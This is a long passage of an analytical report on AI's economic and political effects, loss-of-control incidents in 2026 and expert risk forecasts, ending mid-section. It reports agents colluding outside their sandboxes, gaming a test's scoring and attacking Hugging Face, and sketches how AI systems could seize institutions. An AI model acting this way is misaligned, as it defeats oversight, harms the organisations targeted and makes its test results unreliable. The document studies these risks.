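|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU in 2023 | 51.9 | 19.2 | 9.4 | 16.0 | 44.6 | – |
| Wages 10 points lower | 41.9 | 15.5 | 11.4 | 16.0 | 42.9 | 1.7 |
| Wages roughly halved | 26.0 | 9.6 | 14.5 | 16.0 | 40.1 | 4.5 |
| No wages | 0 | 0 | 19.6 | 16.0 | 35.6 | 9.0 |
| No wages, AI systems do most spending | 0 | 0 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 21.2 | 23.4 |

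If all wages disappeared, governments would lose only about a fifth of their revenue, because the money would go to owners of capital, who also pay tax. Governments could fill the gap by raising the tax on capital income from 19.6% to 28.6%, or the tax on consumption to about 31%.

But people would also have lost their pay, which is a far larger sum. In 2023, workers took home €32.7 of every €100 after tax. To replace all of that as well as its own lost revenue, a government would need another €41.7 and a capital income tax of about 61%. If the economy had tripled in the meantime, however, paying people their old take-home wages would cost only €10.9 of every €100, and a rate of about 40% would be enough.

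Growth helps the government's budget less if people expect public services to grow too. In the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues, machines take over another 5% of tasks in private industry and 2.5% in public services. If services expand with demand, output grows by 12% and the deficit worsens by 0.87% of output. If governments freeze the quantity of services, output grows by 14% and the budget improves by 1.54%. But freezing services doesn't protect the budget if foreigners own the extra machines, which is a serious concern for countries that rent most of their AI from abroad. Income that leaves a country escapes its consumption tax and possibly its capital tax.

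### What would replace taxes on wages

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect governments to rely first on taxing consumption and later, if AI systems come to dominate the economy, on taxing AI capital. Higher taxes on wages would not work for long. In their model, the most a government can raise from wages, as a share of output, is:

w / (1 + εw)

Here w is labour's share of output, and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 41% of output at the EU's 2023 wage share. It drops to 23% when wages are 26% of output, and to less than 5% when wages are 5% of output, even with the government taking 98% of all pay.

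A consumption tax applies to whatever people spend, whether the money comes from wages, dividends or old savings. If the rate stays steady, it doesn't penalise anyone for saving. Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services that households buy, but not the chips and robots that companies use in production, since taxing those would discourage useful investment. They roughly calculate that replacing all American taxes with one consumption tax would require a rate of 37.5%.

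This works only while people do the spending. In the last row of the table, a government would have to tax the AI systems' capital itself, which Korinek and Lockwood compare to harvesting. Suppose the systems' wealth would grow by 20% a year untaxed. An annual levy of 4% leaves it growing by about 15% a year, and revenue grows at the same rate. A levy of 20% raises five times as much in the first year, but the wealth then shrinks by 4% a year. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4%. With a different assumption about how willing people are to wait, it is about 11%.

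Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, finds these changes less radical than they sound, because most rich countries already tax both consumption and capital. He also asks why AI that people don't control would let anyone tax it. The harvesting model assumes that the government can collect the tax. Under lasting disempowerment it probably couldn't, so a tax on AI capital can help people keep some influence only while they still have it.

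Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, conclude that the best time to start taxing AI is when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones. Officials could look for this in employment surveys. But the rule comes from a model of work incentives, and a government worried about losing control of AI might want to start earlier.

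### Rulers who don't depend on taxpayers

A government funded by AI profits would resemble a rentier state, which gets much of its income from selling oil or other resources and so needs less from its people. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as evidence that rulers grow more independent of citizens who don't fund them.

Saudi Arabia fits the argument well. Oil revenue funds much of the state, citizens pay no income tax on their wages, and there are no national elections. The royal family does share the money. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, King Abdullah promised about $130 billion for housing, jobs and higher pay, presumably to keep the unrest from spreading there. A ruler whose AI police could prevent an uprising would have less reason to be generous.

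Kuwait had an elected parliament for most of the period after 1963, even though oil revenue funded almost all government spending. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a democracy with independent courts long before it found oil in 1969. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and saves the state's oil income in a fund worth around $2 trillion. Governments aim to spend about 3% of the fund each year, which covers roughly a fifth to a quarter of the budget. The rest comes largely from taxpayers, who pay 25% VAT on most purchases as well as tax on their wages. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle a windfall, but not what would happen if the state no longer needed its taxpayers.

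Political scientists disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed individual countries over much longer periods, reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil did not make them more autocratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil income that foreign companies had been keeping. Saudi Arabia tripled its VAT to 15% in 2020 without giving people a vote, so taxing people doesn't guarantee them a say in government.

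Oil states are also an imperfect guide to AI because even the richest still need people to run their hospitals and serve in their armed forces. If AI did that work too, states would depend on their people far less than any oil state does. The comparison gives some support to building strong institutions before the money arrives, as Norway did, but one successful country is weak evidence for a general rule.

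### Whether ownership would protect people

The most natural objection to this argument is that people who own enough assets don't need wages. Some retired people already live on dividends and rent. If AI made companies enormously profitable, a family could live well on a modest shareholding, which would also give it votes in those companies.

Most families don't have that shareholding. The richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. Korinek and Lockwood discuss ways to spread ownership before wages fall, such as a state fund that invests in AI companies, or Universal Basic Capital, which would give everyone a stake in them. Such stakes would work like insurance, since they would pay most if AI took most of the income from work.

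Even broad ownership might not preserve people's influence. Suppose people own 99% of all capital, and AI systems hold the other 1% through companies that no person controls. All capital earns 20% a year. The AI systems reinvest everything, while people spend three-quarters of their returns, so people's wealth grows by 5% a year. After 35 years the AI systems hold more than half of all capital, although people are over five times as rich as when they started. People could slow this by saving more, or stop it by banning companies that nobody controls.

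Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a fair example of losing power, but many of those families stayed rich for generations, so it doesn't illustrate falling into poverty well.

The landowners stayed rich because courts kept protecting their land. The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, that people could hope for the same protection from machines far more capable than themselves. He compared the situation to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to offer, so it matters most that the locals obey the law and respect property. If the machines need property law to keep peace among themselves, and the same law covers people, people could do well for a long time.

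The argument's weak point is its assumption that the same law would cover both humans and AI systems. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court held that Native American nations could occupy their land but could sell it only to the government. Settlers had full title to their land and could sell it to anyone. American property law was very useful to the people who ran it, but that did little for Native Americans. Ownership protects people well while they can enforce it. Once they lost that ability, their protection would depend on whether AI systems found human property rights worth keeping, and owning shares would give people no control over that decision.

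### Slow laws and generous governments

The slow pace of legal change offers people only partial protection. Constitutions are hard to amend and courts follow precedent, so people might keep their rights for decades after their work stopped mattering. But a law can keep its wording while its effect changes. For instance, the rule that a company needs a human director would remain law long after directors stopped deciding anything. Slow change can also work against people. Employers face minimum wages, payroll taxes and safety rules when they hire a person and few equivalents when they use AI, so a legislature that does nothing goes on encouraging them to replace staff. And as the emir of Kuwait showed, a ruler who doesn't need much from the public can suspend a constitution quickly.

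Governments could also choose to share the gains, and the budget figures suggest they would have enough money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that sharing through the state would not solve the problem, because people would come to depend on the government for income just when the government stopped depending on them for revenue.

Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, is a small test of whether a government will keep sharing wealth. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment to $1,022, about half of what people had expected, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend had no special protection. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised to pay it in full. Sharing can therefore last while voters can punish a government that stops it, but it is much less secure if their votes no longer decide who governs.

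Weinzierl would rather pay people to work than give everyone a basic income. Large subsidies could support jobs that people find meaningful but that the market doesn't reward. This might be better for workers but wouldn't restore their bargaining power, because a government that pays for work it doesn't need can stop paying. Kulveit and colleagues would also limit AI ownership of assets and require human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to be stopgaps, since every rule that costs money gives companies and rival states a reason to get around it. They also admit that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

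### If AI systems seized control suddenly

In a sudden seizure of control, AI systems might take over key networks or weapons within days, while institutions still had all their staff and most people still had jobs. The systems could capture the institutions they found useful. A tax office, for example, might keep sending bills as before while the money went wherever the AI systems directed it. The systems could bypass other institutions, leaving a parliament to pass laws that nobody carried out. They could discard the rest, such as a stock exchange, if they planned production themselves and had no use for share prices.

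Captured institutions can look normal, as they did in Denmark under German occupation. In March 1943, three years after the invasion, almost 90% of Danish voters turned out for a parliamentary election, which had no effect on who controlled the country. Germany had left the Danish government and courts in place partly because it wanted Danish food and didn't want to use troops to run the country. When strikes and sabotage spread that August, Germany imposed martial law and the Danish government stopped functioning. AI systems that could run farms and offices themselves would need less human cooperation than Germany did, so they would have less reason to leave human institutions in place.

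The warning signs of gradual disempowerment would be little help against a sudden seizure of control by AI systems, because wages could still make up half of all income when it happened. But gradual disempowerment would make a sudden seizure easier. AI systems that took control in 2026 would still need people to run power stations and repair data centres, and those people could refuse. After decades of automation, people's refusal to work might not stop the AI systems.

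## Estimating how likely a loss of control is

People lost control of AI systems many times in 2026, but no known case stopped an important market or payment system. Researchers can therefore start from records when they estimate the likelihood of contained incidents, but they have only forecasts for recoverable disruptions. Forecasts of lasting disempowerment and extinction cover such long periods that nobody can check them yet.

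### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented case began on 7 July, during an OpenAI test of its agents' hacking skills. OpenAI had put about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, computing environments meant to be sealed off. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents used an unauthorised message board and found a way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the cheating. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

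The attack was a contained incident because it lasted only days and did limited damage. But the researchers running the test didn't know about it, and OpenAI didn't link it to its own agents until a week after it ended, so the company couldn't have stepped in to stop it.

Most of these details come from three outside investigators who spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

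Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article (*Bloomberg*). Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

The Bank of England warned in November that recent incidents showed how hard it is to control AI agents, including "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". Multi-agent dynamics matter for banks because a bank that tests its agents one at a time could miss behaviour that appears only when hundreds of them communicate. The warning did not include an estimate of how often control will fail.

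### What the incident counts measure

The Loss of Control Observatory has the most systematic count of smaller incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with money from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method. The researchers search the social network X for posts that contain screenshots or shared transcripts of people's exchanges with AI systems. They score each report out of nine for evidence of scheming (covertly pursuing goals that users or developers didn't intend) or related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. After removing duplicates, they count each report that scores at least five as an incident.

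Researchers found 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion of the subject doesn't fully explain the increase. Greater use of agents could still explain part of it, since nobody knows how many exchanges went well. The incidents equal 0.4% of the 183,420 transcripts analysed, but that isn't a failure rate, because the researchers had searched for words related to scheming.

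The monthly count kept rising and passed 300 in July, nearly double the June figure, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated news summary. News of the Hugging Face attack may have encouraged people to report misbehaviour they would otherwise have ignored. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that more than 1,600 incidents were recorded in 2026.

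An incident enters the count only if someone notices it, thinks it matters and posts it on X. Eastern Eye reports that most of the people who did so in 2026 were software developers. The Observatory believes it misses many cases. A bank whose agent had altered customer records, for example, would have good reason not to post a screenshot. Screenshots can also be faked. The total counts a deleted file the same as a break-in at another company, so economists can't use it to judge whether the damage is growing.

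### From incidents to catastrophe

Insurers can estimate the chance of a large fire from the number of small ones because their records include both. Records of AI incidents include no catastrophes, so nobody knows whether to expect one per thousand small incidents, one per billion or none.

Linking these behaviours to a loss of control requires an argument about causes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the behaviours they found precursors, because a system that took control from people would also have to disregard instructions, get around safeguards and lie. The same behaviour could do far more harm as systems become more capable and people trust them with more important work. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that developers won't correct the behaviour first and that people won't be able to stop the system.

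The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out such assumptions one by one. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* describes his method, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. His 2021 report covered the period to 2070 and used these figures, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts very capably | 65% |
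| They have strong reasons to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until people permanently lose power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The 2026 incidents bear mostly on the third and fourth steps. If they made both of those certain, the product would rise to about 20%:

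0.65 × 0.80 × 1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.20

The incidents leave the fourth step far from certain, since they caused far less than $1 trillion in damage. They could also make the fifth step less likely by prompting better safeguards, or pauses like OpenAI's in September. The risk of a catastrophe could therefore fall even as incidents become more common.

Multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps can also give too low an estimate. People who are reluctant to call any step nearly certain will get a small product however strong the evidence is. Carlsmith's chain also leaves out gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require any AI system to seek power.

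Better investigations would make incidents more informative. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants to know, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. An incident caused by one faulty training run that the developer can correct reveals less about future models than behaviour that returns after every correction.

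### Forecasts of a recoverable disruption

AI agents have not yet caused a recoverable disruption, but this is only slightly reassuring. Even if the chance of one were 50% a year, there would be a 25% chance of two years passing without one.

The most relevant forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. The public's figure was 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event occurred, there was an even chance it would happen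 by 2035. For the experts, that implies roughly a 31% chance by 2035, though multiplying two medians gives only an approximation.

These figures cover more than loss of control. They include a cyberattack by criminals using AI and an accident that killed 50 people without disturbing the economy, but not a payments failure that cost $50 billion and killed nobody. Going by these figures, serious harm from AI is more likely than not by 2050, but nobody has separated out how much of that probability comes from cases in which people lose control of a system and a market or payment service stops.

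A study of 272 experts is much more pessimistic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked them in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk, with catastrophic outcomes defined by examples such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the world carried on as usual, they put the chance of such an outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%:

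1 − 0.90¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

The risks overlap, so the figure implied by the answers is lower. Some, such as unemployment and environmental harm, would also build up gradually rather than happen as single events. Still, the panel's experts gave only about a 16% chance that an event with a much lower threshold for deaths would happen by 2031. Asking about risks one at a time may encourage people to give each a substantial probability without checking what the answers add up to.

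### Surveys of AI researchers

The extinction figure that newspapers quote most often comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before the 2026 incidents. It asked for the probability that future advances in AI cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

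The group invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about one in ten replied. People who worry about AI may have been more willing than others to fill in the questionnaire, though they may also have been less willing. The survey probably underrepresents researchers from frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

The median rose from 5% in the 2023 survey to 10% a year later, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the higher median doesn't mean that concern doubled. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of them change their minds. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers from 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%.

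Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely it was that people's inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, twice the median when the question covered any kind of AI advance, even though the narrower case can't be more likely than the broader one. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a related complaint from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who thought the survey framed its questions from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction.

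Some people who have worked at AI companies give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss in an interview that SMARTmania describes. The organisation that published the interview found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they aren't representative. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

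Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models, and the median answer was again 10%, with far less variation than among people. The models had probably learned the figure from published surveys, so their answers aren't separate evidence for it.

### Why experts and professional forecasters disagree

The clearest comparison of AI experts and superforecasters dates from 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament held between June and October of that year for superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, compared with about 2% for the median superforecaster. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%.

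Superforecasters usually begin with how often similar things have happened. No technology has wiped out humanity, but past events are a poor guide to a technology with no close precedent. Experts are more likely to begin with how advanced AI could cause a disaster, and a detailed story can make a disaster seem more likely than it is.

Small disagreements also accumulate. If two people work through a six-step chain like Carlsmith's, and one gives every step a probability 30% lower than the other does, their final answers differ more than eightfold:

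1 / 0.70⁶ ≈ 8.5

The selection of experts may matter too. In the tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement treats AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. Some may have become experts on AI risk because they were already worried, though others may be worried because they know the subject well. The attendance figures don't show how common each is.

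Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known within a year or two, and they have sometimes been badly wrong about AI. In 2022 they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow AI progress, but it doesn't show whether fast progress would end in catastrophe.

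Some of the disagreement may come from different expectations about how fast AI will progress. In 2026 the median expert on the panel gave a 2% chance of the same kind of catastrophe by 2100 if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if it progressed rapidly. These figures are close to the 2022 estimates of superforecasters and experts, respectively.

An experiment in 2023 suggests that speed isn't the whole explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about the risk worked together to find out why. The worried group initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. They looked for questions that events could settle by 2030, but learning the answer to one of the best would, on average,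 close only about one percentage point of the gap. The groups agreed more over longer periods. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%.

### From a cumulative probability to an annual hazard

A forecast for 2035 and another for 2100 can't be compared until both refer to the same length of time. The usual way is to convert each into an annual hazard, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If that hazard is h every year, the chance of getting through T years safely is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. A cumulative probability P therefore gives:

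h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 5% chance over 10 years is about 0.51% a year, while 5% over 75 years is about 0.07% a year. Dividing the probability by the number of years is nearly as accurate for small probabilities but not for large ones. For the panel's 62% by 2050, that gives 2.5% a year, when the correct figure is 3.9%.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Probability | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
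| Panel experts, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 62% by 2050 | 3.9% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Over 10% in 10 years | Over 1% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 20% by 2100 | 0.29% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 12% by 2100 | 0.16% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die | 10% by 2100 | 0.14% |
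| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Over 10% of people die | 2% by 2100 | 0.03% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 2% by 2100 | 0.03% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 0.12% by 2100 | 0.0015% |

The table omits AI Impacts' 10% because the question had no time limit. The hazard would be 0.42% a year if the 10% were spread over the next 25 years, and 0.05% if it were spread over 200. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes another version of the question that asks about the next hundred years. Its median in 2023 was 5%, or about 0.05% a year.

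The formula assumes that the hazard never changes, which is unlikely. The panel's experts put the chance of catastrophe, if AI progresses rapidly, at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. That works out at about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards. Using the 75-year average of 0.14% would understate the risk before 2050, the period that matters most to somebody buying a thirty-year bond.

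### Common errors

The time spans of these estimates are easy to mix up. A summary above the Los Angeles Times article applies the estimate of more than 10% to "this decade", but in the article itself Hubinger speaks of the next decade. If "this decade" means the years to the end of 2030, the implied annual risk rises from about 1% to 2.4%.

An equally serious problem is that the estimates cover different outcomes. AI Impacts asks about extinction and permanent disempowerment together, so its 10% covers both, not extinction alone. The tournament counted only deaths, so its 2% leaves out a future in which everyone lives comfortably but no longer controls anything, and it isn't an upper limit on the chance of all the worst outcomes. The panel's 3.9% a year shouldn't be applied to the $2.2 trillion payments failure in the Lloyd's study, because an event costing a small fraction of that could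 meet the panel's definition.

People also confuse the share of experts who hold a view with the probability that it is right. The panel asked its members what percentage of the panel would later choose each of three descriptions of AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute had reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected this after the criticism, according to comments on its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. A survey of 103 researchers in October 2026 could be misread in the same way. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% of them found it very plausible that AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years. That figure is the share of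 researchers who held this view, not the probability that they are right.

### Deciding when estimates differ tenfold

When estimates are far apart, their average depends heavily on the kind of average used. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric average, which treats being ten times too high and ten times too low as equally bad, is about 1.5%. The ordinary average is correct for someone who thinks each group is equally likely to be right, but it is then about half the worried group's estimate, because the other group's is so small.

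It is usually more useful to keep the whole range and work out the probability at which the decision would change. In the earlier example, OpenAI's two-week withdrawal of its products cost $5.8 billion and halved the chance of a $2.2 trillion loss, so it was worth doing only if the initial chance was above about 0.53%. An official doesn't need to settle which of her advisers is right if all their estimates fall on the same side of that threshold. She can leave the products on sale if the estimates run from 0.01% to 0.1%, or order the withdrawal just as confidently if they run from 1% to 10%.

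The disagreement matters only when the range runs from, say, 0.1% to 1%. It might then be worth waiting for more evidence, if waiting is safe, or a cheaper measure might be enough. A training pause that also halved the chance of the loss would be worth its $0.8 billion cost at any initial chance above about 0.07%, so it would be worthwhile on any of her advisers' estimates. But if the danger came from a model already on sale, pausing the training of the next one might not reduce it at all.

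## Reading market prices for signs of the risk

Unlike people who answer surveys about AI, investors lose money if they are wrong, so an official whose advisers' estimates of the risk differ tenfold might hope that market prices could settle the matter. Long-term government bonds are the best place to look, because their owners have to care what the world will be like in ten or thirty years. The evidence consists of economic theory, comparisons between countries, and a study of bond yields around the release of new AI models.

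### Why expecting the end should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) should rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill everyone. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in twenty years, and no reason to save if they expect everyone to be dead by then. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

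Economists call the underlying formula the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction written separately, it is:

r = ρ + δ + γg

- r is the real interest rate per year.
- ρ is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting a year.
- δ is the annual hazard of extinction.
- g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person.
- γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra pound half as much.

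With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 1.8% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 2.8%. Now suppose that investors come to believe there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Converted to an annual hazard as before, that is:

δ = 1 − 0.90^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

The real interest rate rises by about 1.05 percentage points, to 3.85%. If a bond makes a single payment after ten years, and there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to collect it, buyers should offer about 10% less for the bond. Over ten years, that discount adds about 1.05 percentage points to the bond's annual yield.

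Rapid growth could have a much larger effect. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the same formula would give a real interest rate of 31%.

### When fear would lower rates

The formula treats growth as certain. When people are unsure what they will earn, they save more, which lowers interest rates. In a common version of the model, this lowers the rate by half of γ² times the variance of growth. If γ is 2 and growth typically differs from its average by 10 percentage points a year, the reduction is 2 percentage points, enough to hide the effect of a substantial fear of extinction on interest rates.

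The effect on interest rates therefore depends on which kind of loss of control investors fear.

| What investors expect from AI | Effect on long-term real rates | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contained incidents | Almost none | Lifetime incomes hardly change |
| A recoverable disruption | Down | People want safe savings for a bad year |
| Lasting disempowerment | Up or down | It depends on whether bonds would still pay |
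| Extinction | Up | Nobody will need savings |
| Rapid growth | Usually up | People will be richer later |

Expected growth does not always raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", and Chow and colleagues accept a version of this point. If AI keeps inventing products that people badly want, such as a cure for ageing, extra money stays valuable to them however rich they become, so they keep saving. They also keep saving if they care only about being richer than their neighbours. Neither exception changes how the risk of extinction affects saving.

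### Evidence from other countries

To test the link with growth, Chow and colleagues used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields directly show a real interest rate. Because few countries issue such bonds, the researchers also estimated real interest rates by subtracting professional forecasters' inflation predictions from ordinary bond yields, using survey data covering 89 countries.

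When forecasters raised their ten-year growth predictions by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point. But changes in expected growth never explained more than about a tenth of the changes in real rates, and often explained only a hundredth. The growth forecasts in the data also changed by only fractions of a point, so they are a weak basis for predicting what would happen if people expected growth of 30%.

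No comparable test exists for extinction, because nobody has a record of how the risk has changed. Chow and colleagues rely on studies of people who learned something about their own lifespan. After a new AIDS treatment became available in Malawi, people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people plan less for a future they don't expect to see, but they don't show that investors would react the same way to an argument about AI.

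The paper's June 2026 version keeps the main conclusion. In Christensen and Rudebusch's (2026) summary, either rapid growth or a rogue AI that threatened humanity would raise long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, add that the paper again finds higher real rates where forecast or actual growth is higher, and that it allows for uncertainty pushing rates down.

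### Why a high rate could mean riches or ruin

In a January 2023 blog post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculated what interest rates would be if investors shared the AI forecasts of the time. They assumed a 2% chance each year that transformative AI would arrive, rising later to 4%. If it arrived, they assumed a 15% chance that it would kill everyone and an 85% chance that economic growth would jump to 30%. Under these assumptions, the thirty-year real interest rate would be 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if AI never transformed the economy. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points. They concluded that investors did not consider transformative AI nearly this likely.

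The same model suggests that real interest rates are a poor measure of the risk of losing control. Raising the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% increased the real rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The two outcomes affect rates similarly because a bond's future payment is worth almost nothing to an investor who expects to be either dead or extremely rich. A real rate of 6% would suggest that investors expected an enormous change, but it wouldn't show whether they expected a good or bad one.

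Halperin still held this view on 31 March 2026, when he recorded Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). In a passage quoted by the economist Scott Sumner, he said that very rapid growth was possible but that market prices showed no expectation of it in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next twenty.

### Bond yields around thirty AI releases

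Andrews and Farboodi asked whether investors in government bonds respond to AI news. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how US government bond yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, then repeated the measurement with 15 days on each side. They started before the release because outsiders often get to try a model early.

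Bond yields fell after new AI models were released, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The Ramsey rule predicts that yields would have risen if the new models had made investors expect faster growth or extinction.

To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times and repeated the calculation. If releases had no effect, changes as extreme as the real ones would turn up about 4% of the time with the shorter windows and 13% with the longer ones, after a correction for the number of different bonds they tested.

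They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around 17 releases, which suggests that those models were better than people had expected, and later around the other 13. The fall in yields came mostly around the 17 releases, for which the chance of such extreme changes was under 1% with the shorter windows and 4% with the longer ones. Yields showed no clear change around the other 13.

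This is careful work on a small sample. The 30 windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period contained only about 800, so the windows overlap. The researchers separated the overlapping effects by assuming that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up. The pattern held when they controlled for economic news and compared the releases with Federal Reserve meetings and government bond auctions. It also held when they removed any single date, but removing certain sets of two or three dates made the result statistically insignificant.

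### Why yields might have fallen

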